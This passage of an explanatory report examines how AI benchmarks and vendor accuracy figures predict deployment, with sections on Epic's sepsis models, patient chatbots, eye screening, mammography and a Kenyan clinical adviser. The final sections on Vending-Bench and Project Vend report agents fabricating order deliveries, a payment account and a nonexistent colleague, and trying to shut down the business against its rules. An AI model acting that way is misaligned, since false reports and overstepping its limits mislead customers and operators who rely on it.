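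Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That could be true even if the studies' accuracy figures are right, because a mediocre alert may still prompt a nurse to check a patient who needs it. But it doesn't explain why hospitals measured a much lower AUROC than Epic had. Singh offered Epic a better defence when he said that its analysis was not wrong, but used a definition of sepsis that he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital that read "AUROC 0.76 to 0.83" on the information sheet would have needed to know that definition to predict how well the model would perform there.

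### Five Epic models in other hospitals

Some of Epic's other prediction models held up much better. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, that tested Epic's models outside the company. They could pool the results for five models. The last two columns of the table show how many patient groups researchers tested each model on, and the lowest and highest AUROC.

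| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Groups tested | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.58–0.65 |

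All five pooled figures are lower than Epic's, but the gap ranges from 0.01 to 0.15, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. A sixth model, which predicts death in intensive care, had only one external test, in which its AUROC was 0.89, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported.

Some of the lowest scores come from patients the developers probably did not have in mind. The readmission model's 0.51 comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics by infusion at home. The same model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke hospitals, in line with Epic's figure. The deterioration model's 0.63 comes from 500 patients with COVID-19.

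The end-of-life index shows how the choice of patients affects an AUROC. Two of its three external tests included only people with cancer, and one of those included only people whose cancer had spread. It is easier to predict who will die in a general population, where most people are healthy, than in a group where everyone is seriously ill. The fairest comparison with Epic's 0.89 is probably the test on 215,731 people aged 65 or over, where the index scored 0.82. That is still clearly lower, but the gap is only about half as large as the pooled figure implies.

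Nine of the 11 results for the sepsis model come from general admissions at nine hospitals in one network, and even the best of these, 0.72, is below the bottom of Epic's range, so unusual patients don't explain the low scores. The model did worst in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, scoring 0.54 and 0.56. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that accuracy was also lower where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

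A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know how much results vary between hospitals, as well as the average. Patel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the sepsis model, but this describes the uncertainty in the average. The range in which one more hospital's result would probably fall, called a prediction interval, is wider:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1 ÷ n)

Here m is the mean of the earlier results, s is their standard deviation, n is how many there are, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. The 11 results have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.063, and t is 2.23, so the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.79. The model could therefore have been useless or fairly good at a twelfth hospital. The true range is probably wider, because nine of the results come from one network and the other two from the same Michigan hospital.

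Published tests may not be typical either. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make the pooled figures too high. The opposite bias is also possible, since journal editors may be more interested in a popular product that fails than in one that works as described.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. It uses gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a published clinical definition, instead of billing codes. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that hospitals compute from their records, a patient has sepsis if an organ begins to fail around the time of a suspected infection, meaning one for which clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. This definition is better than a billing code, but it still leaves out any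 patient whose infection nobody treated.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched the model on. Epic had told them that the model's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at its own three test sites. To compare the four health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

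| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's figure was accurate this time, though it was too low for two of the four systems. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 scored higher in every system. This favourable result is more persuasive because Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both this study and the critical 2021 one.

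The model was live during the test, so its alerts could have helped make its predictions come true. A clinician who receives an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can make a borderline patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. Two studies in which staff could not see the scores also found high AUROCs (0.86 and 0.89), so the alerts probably don't explain much of the result.

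Most of the alerts would still have been false. A PPV of 13% to 26% means between four and eight alerts for every correct one. At Michigan, the figures in the table imply alerts on about 19% of encounters, roughly the same share as version 1 produced in the 2021 study, so nurses would have been interrupted about as often. With that many alerts, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases and version 1 caught 33%. This is a considerable improvement, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients.

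MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV (the share of alerts that were correct) than Oregon or Emory, because only 1.8% of its encounters involved sepsis. A buyer who ranked the four health systems by AUROC would have put Oregon third, although it had the highest PPV.

The thresholds varied even more. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. Swapping thresholds would have caused Michigan to miss many more patients and given Emory many more false alarms. The end-of-life index has the same problem. At a threshold of 45, it identified 63% of the deaths among patients with advanced cancer in one study but only 23% of those among older adults in another, according to Patel and colleagues. A vendor's recommended threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts a hospital will get, even if the vendor's AUROC is correct.

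### Local tuning

Epic designed version 2 so that each hospital can retrain it on local data, and recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group that includes nine hospitals. Epic fixed the type of model, the list of inputs and the settings that control training. The hospital group matched each input to the corresponding item in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. When the group tested the model on 198,494 encounters from 2024, the AUROC was 0.89.

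All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had also tuned the model, so their results can't show how it performs as delivered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital encounters at three Boston-area hospitals. It scored 0.86, at the top of Epic's range. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%.

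This evidence comes from only one hospital group, and nobody in these studies compared the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients. But it suggests that much of version 2's improvement came from the new model and the new definition of sepsis, and that hospitals would have seen that improvement without tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

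A hospital that tunes the model by retraining it ends up with a slightly different model, which neither Epic nor any other hospital has tested. Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86 is then evidence that its method tends to produce good models, but the hospital still has to find out whether its own model is good.

### The cases that the test left out

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless complete blood count results are available, because the early scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

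The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores that clinicians would see. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients the model will detect has to include the excluded patients. If they all count as missed, the sensitivity of 60% falls to 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.70) and 54% at Emory (0.60 × 0.90). Some of these patients may have arrived so obviously ill that no one needed an alert. Even so, two hospitals with the same reported sensitivity would have had noticeably different results, mainly because one obtained blood counts sooner or received more patients who already had sepsis.

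### Scoring by the stay or by the single prediction

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Evaluators have to decide whether to judge its performance over each whole stay or at each score, and this choice can change the result from excellent to poor.

Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for ten hours on Monday, and the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. An evaluator who judges the model once per hospital stay records one success, with two days' warning. An evaluator who judges each score by whether sepsis follows within four hours records 40 false alarms from Monday alone. Both methods are valid, but judging by stay suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while judging by prediction suits one that wants staff to act on an alert straight away.

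The four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over whole stays, but 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window. With the shorter window, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues found a larger difference. When they scored the untuned model by hospital stay, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave about six false alerts for each true one. When they scored each prediction instead, using an eight-hour window, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts rose to about 24 for each true one.

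Some researchers argue that giving each hospital stay a single score is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, the evaluator takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, the evaluator uses the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In real use, nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin, so nobody could choose the right eight hours.

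The 0.62 may understate the model's performance, however. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour window and obtained 0.84 with their tuned model. Tuning may explain part of the difference, and so may the method of calculation. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission, starting with the second, and averaged the results. Their figure therefore excludes any benefit the model would get from sepsis being much more common at the beginning of a stay than later.

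Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce interruptions for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, and the muting then suppressed the correct one. A vendor who measured the model without muting could not have predicted this, because the hospital chooses the muting rule.

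### Which definition, and which patients

The definition of sepsis still affected measured performance after Epic stopped using billing codes. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same encounters with three definitions that American hospitals already use. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition in Medicare's hospital quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. A vendor could honestly report any of these figures. The number of encounters with sepsis also varied with the definition, from 2,366 to 5,832.

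Small changes within one definition can have a similar effect. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared several kinds of model on intensive care records, using three interpretations of when Sepsis-3 begins. Under a given interpretation, choosing the best kind of model raised AUROC by 1 to 5 percentage points. Changing the interpretation shifted AUROC by up to 6 points, so if two products were tested with different onset times, the difference in their scores may come from the onset times rather than the products.

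The mix of patients had the largest effect at Mass General Brigham. About two-thirds of the encounters there were emergency department visits by people who then went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. The admitted group excluded many of the easy cases, so the model had to distinguish sick patients with sepsis from sick patients without it. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

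This also makes the improvement since 2021 look bigger than it was. The AUROC at Michigan rose from 0.63 to 0.82 between the two studies, but the first covered hospital admissions and the second also included emergency patients who were never admitted. The side-by-side comparison of the two versions is better evidence because it used the same patients and definition for both.

Version 2 did much better than version 1 on the test for leakage. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they cut off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate test. Version 2 can apparently identify some patients before a clinician suspects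 sepsis, which version 1 could not do at Michigan, but part of its accuracy may still come from clinicians' suspicions.

### Models from other developers

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, held up well in other hospitals. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives 0.882 for the original test on held-back Duke data and 0.943 for a later test, which used Duke patients from 2018, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The AUROC was above 0.882 at all four Ohio departments and above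 0.943 at one.

The test was demanding because the Ohio data came from 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic and at least four years after the training data. People who had developed the model at Duke took part, so the test was not independent. It also covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving. Duke's own definition of sepsis applied in both places, which removed a source of disagreement that had affected the Epic comparisons.

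At 60% sensitivity, the PPV in Ohio was between 16% and 24%, about the same as for Epic's version 2. The department with the highest AUROC had the lowest PPV.

False alerts are harder to avoid in children's emergency departments, where sepsis is rarer. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent test of a vendor's model at two such departments. Only 0.34% of the 331,061 visits after the model's introduction involved sepsis. At that rate, a model with 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity, as Epic's version 2 had at MetroHealth, would have a PPV of about 5%. The tested model was substantially less accurate than its vendor had reported, and the researchers attributed the difficulty of transferring such figures to local workflows, record-keeping and patients. Nevertheless, children with sepsis received fluids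 about 17 minutes sooner after the model was introduced. The study compared two periods, so other changes in care may have contributed, but a model that is less accurate than its vendor reported may still have some benefit.

Algorithms that read medical images have a longer record of external testing. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 algorithms that developers or other researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Performance fell for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (about half), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (about a quarter).

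If moving to new data made no difference on average, about half of the algorithms would have done worse by chance. The fact that 81% did worse suggests that algorithms tend to lose accuracy on new data, though usually not much. Most of these were research algorithms rather than products on sale, and people may have been more willing to publish tests that went well. A hospital that knew nothing else about an imaging algorithm could reasonably expect it to lose a few points of accuracy, with about a one-in-four chance of losing ten or more.

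## What happens when patients and clinicians use a system that tests well?

External validation tests a model on new patients, but it usually leaves out the people who will use the model. A sepsis model's AUROC doesn't depend on whether a nurse believes the alert, and an imaging algorithm's accuracy doesn't depend on whether a busy clinic can take a clear photograph. Several studies that tested systems together with their users got very different results. In one, people who consulted a chatbot were worse at naming a possible illness than people who used their usual methods. In another, radiologists working with AI found 29% more breast cancers and did 44% less reading than those working without it.

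### Patients with a chatbot

Over 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,298 British adults in autumn 2024 to test how much chatbots help (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios that people might face in everyday life, such as a student's sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control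 group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on web searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
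| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

Bean and colleagues write in their summary that people who used the models did no better than the control group. The users were significantly worse at naming conditions, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of getting one right.

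A patient's safety depends more on choosing the right action than on the measure that fell from 94.9% to under 34.5%. The models started with a much lower score for choosing the right action, and that score fell less. Someone who forecast the chatbots' usefulness from the 94.9% would have ignored the users and also chosen the higher of two available scores.

### Where the information went missing

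The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model. In every 100 cases, the models could identify a relevant condition in about 95 when they had all the facts, but mentioned one in about 69 when a participant supplied the facts. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 35 cases, so the second drop was larger than the first.

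People often left out facts that the model needed. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. The Decoder describes one conversation in which Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant hadn't said where the pain was.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

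Participants had trouble recognising relevant conditions when a model suggested them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement added very little. This is unsurprising, because people ask for medical advice when they can't work out the answer themselves.

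### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. An exam question supplies the important facts and a short list of answers that includes the correct one, whereas the participants had to decide which facts to mention and which suggestion to believe, and they made mistakes in both decisions.

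Testing with people is slow, so some developers use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. They did better than real people on both measures.

Simulated and real patients mostly struggled with different scenarios, so a tester couldn't use the simulated results to correct for this optimism. When simulated patients were ten points more accurate at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real people were only two to three points more accurate. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real patients' accuracy. These estimates have wide margins of error because they come from only ten scenarios, but they are far from the one-for-one match a tester would want.

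The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient repeats its script fully and clearly, while people forget things and ask about whatever worries them. Simulated patients might predict real behaviour better if they were instructed to be vaguer, but a developer would still need results from real people to find out.

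### Scripted illness and old models

The participants were not ill and read their symptoms from a script. A person in pain might describe the symptoms better because they feel them, or worse because they are frightened. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results might differ for rare ones. The Decoder adds that the researchers used the models without the chat products built around them, did not instruct them on how to question a patient, and did not test any reasoning models.

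All three models are now long out of date. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on questions based on mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family each answered at least 39% correctly, while GPT-4o answered at most 15% correctly. The questions were difficult by design, so these scores don't show how often the models ordinarily make mistakes, but GPT-4o's successors clearly did better. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses before that point.

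Advisory Board reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of more than half of the medical emergencies in a *Nature Medicine* study. Other researchers dispute the finding, partly because the study used an exam-like format that differs from how people write to a chatbot.

The 34.5% figure is too old to use as a forecast for current chatbots. The newer studies don't replace it, because none of them repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment by giving newer models to members of the public. A better model might recover some of the lost accuracy by asking about missing symptoms, but people might still not recognise or follow the right advice.

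Medical training does not guarantee that people using an AI system will do as well as the system does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, describes a randomised trial with written cases. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### An accurate eye test in Thai clinics

Google had run into a related problem several years earlier with software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains why the software appealed to Thailand, which had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the lab and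 could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the system. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

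An accuracy figure can leave out rejected images. If a system rejects 20% of images and reads 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct reading for 76% of the images that nurses take. A stricter quality threshold can raise the accuracy figure while leaving more patients without a result, so a buyer needs to know the rejection rate too.

The project team changed the procedure during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Google researcher Beede writes that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside patients' records, so that patients were no longer referred automatically.

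The model's accuracy did hold up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. The laboratory result predicted the quality of the system's readings well but could not predict how many patients would get one. According to HIT Consultant, the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

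### Mammography in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, provides one of the clearest examples of a system that kept its benefits in practice. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) in the Swedish programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists advice as they read.

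According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% fewer readings to do. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

Removing the second reader might have caused some cancers to be missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This result met the trial's goal of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse.

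ScreenPoint, however, promoted the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital could reasonably expect the software to save reading time without missing more cancers, but it should not count on a 12% drop in interval cancers.

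The value of finding the extra cancers is also uncertain. AI support led to 1.4 more diagnoses per 1,000 women at screening but only about 0.2 fewer in the period afterwards. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

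AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, software that highlights suspicious areas during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate before-and-after study, the detection rate when doctors worked without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to it. If that decline is real, part of the software's apparent benefit after a few years could come from doctors having become worse at finding adenomas on their own.

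### An adviser for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a patient's visit when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

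*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda then rebuilt the tool. The new version, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Clinicians were also getting too many red warnings, so Penda made the tool more lenient about incomplete medical histories.

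Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, not a significant difference. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model, GPT-4o.

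In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

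After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. The raw percentages can be misleading if patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse whoever treats them.

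The trial was too small to detect a modest reduction in treatment failure. The researchers had planned for treatment failure to halve, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would have required more than 50,000 patients, based on the standard sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician.

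The trial did support the earlier finding about clinicians' decisions. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. However, reviewers in both studies judged quality from written notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes and lets them copy in its suggestions, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

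Like the chatbot users in Britain, clinicians often did not act on all of the good advice they received. The reviewers considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed another 57.3%.

Two weeks may have been too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult led her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The benefit of that referral could take years to appear.

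The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why some of the benefits survived

| | What users had to supply | Place in existing work | Changes made before measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in Britain | A description of symptoms and a judgement about the answer | None | Only the instructions to participants | Worse at naming conditions, no better at choosing an action |
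| Eye screening in Thailand | A clear, well-lit photograph | Nurses already took photographs | The team changed referrals during the study | Accurate readings, but more than a fifth of images rejected |
| Mammography in Sweden | Nothing new | Radiologists already read every mammogram | The researchers set new reading rules in advance | More cancers found with less reading |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Notes that clinicians already wrote | Part of the existing records system | Penda rebuilt the tool after its first version | Better notes and plans, no proven benefit to patients |

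The tools that required the least from their users did best. The Swedish radiologists didn't have to describe anything to the software, and the Kenyan clinicians only had to write their usual notes. The British participants had to work out for themselves which symptoms mattered, which is the hardest part of a medical consultation.

These four cases also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Finding a tumour in an image is a much narrower task than advising someone about any symptom, and radiologists know far more about mammograms than the public knows about headaches. The two versions of AI Consult are easier to compare because they ran in the same clinics. Penda never tested them side by side, but it found that good advice was not enough when clinicians had to ask for it.

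A system can also fail even if it fits into existing work. Epic's first sepsis model ran inside the hospital's own records system and needed no extra information from nurses, but its predictions were poor.

A tool's results also apply less well to places that haven't fitted it to their own users. Penda spent about a year learning when to interrupt its clinicians, and the tool's effect on errors grew after Penda started encouraging them to use it. A clinic that bought access to the same language model without doing that work should expect results closer to those of Penda's first version.

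## What do deployed agents show about the tests that came before them?

An agent's mistake on Monday can spoil its work on Tuesday, and a test made of separate questions doesn't measure this effect. Developers have responded with longer tests that look more like paid work. Checking how well these tests predict performance in deployment requires running the same kind of job both as a test and for real. The best-documented such comparison uses a vending machine business.

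### A simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, built a simulated business for *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs the business by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the benchmark measures whether a language model can keep making sensible decisions over a long period.

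PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* gives the early results from a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, while a person who ran the same business finished with $844. A reader could have concluded from these scores that AI was ready to run a real vending machine.

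But $844 was a low standard. Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that version, far more than the top models earned.

Some early runs were also strange in ways the averages did not show. In one, Claude acted as though its orders had arrived when they had not, and failed to stock the machine. After ten days without sales, it tried to close the business, which the rules did not allow. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

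### The same job with real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

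The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes, a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid.

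It also gave discounts to people who asked for them. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. The agent announced a plan to end discount codes but offered them again within days. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

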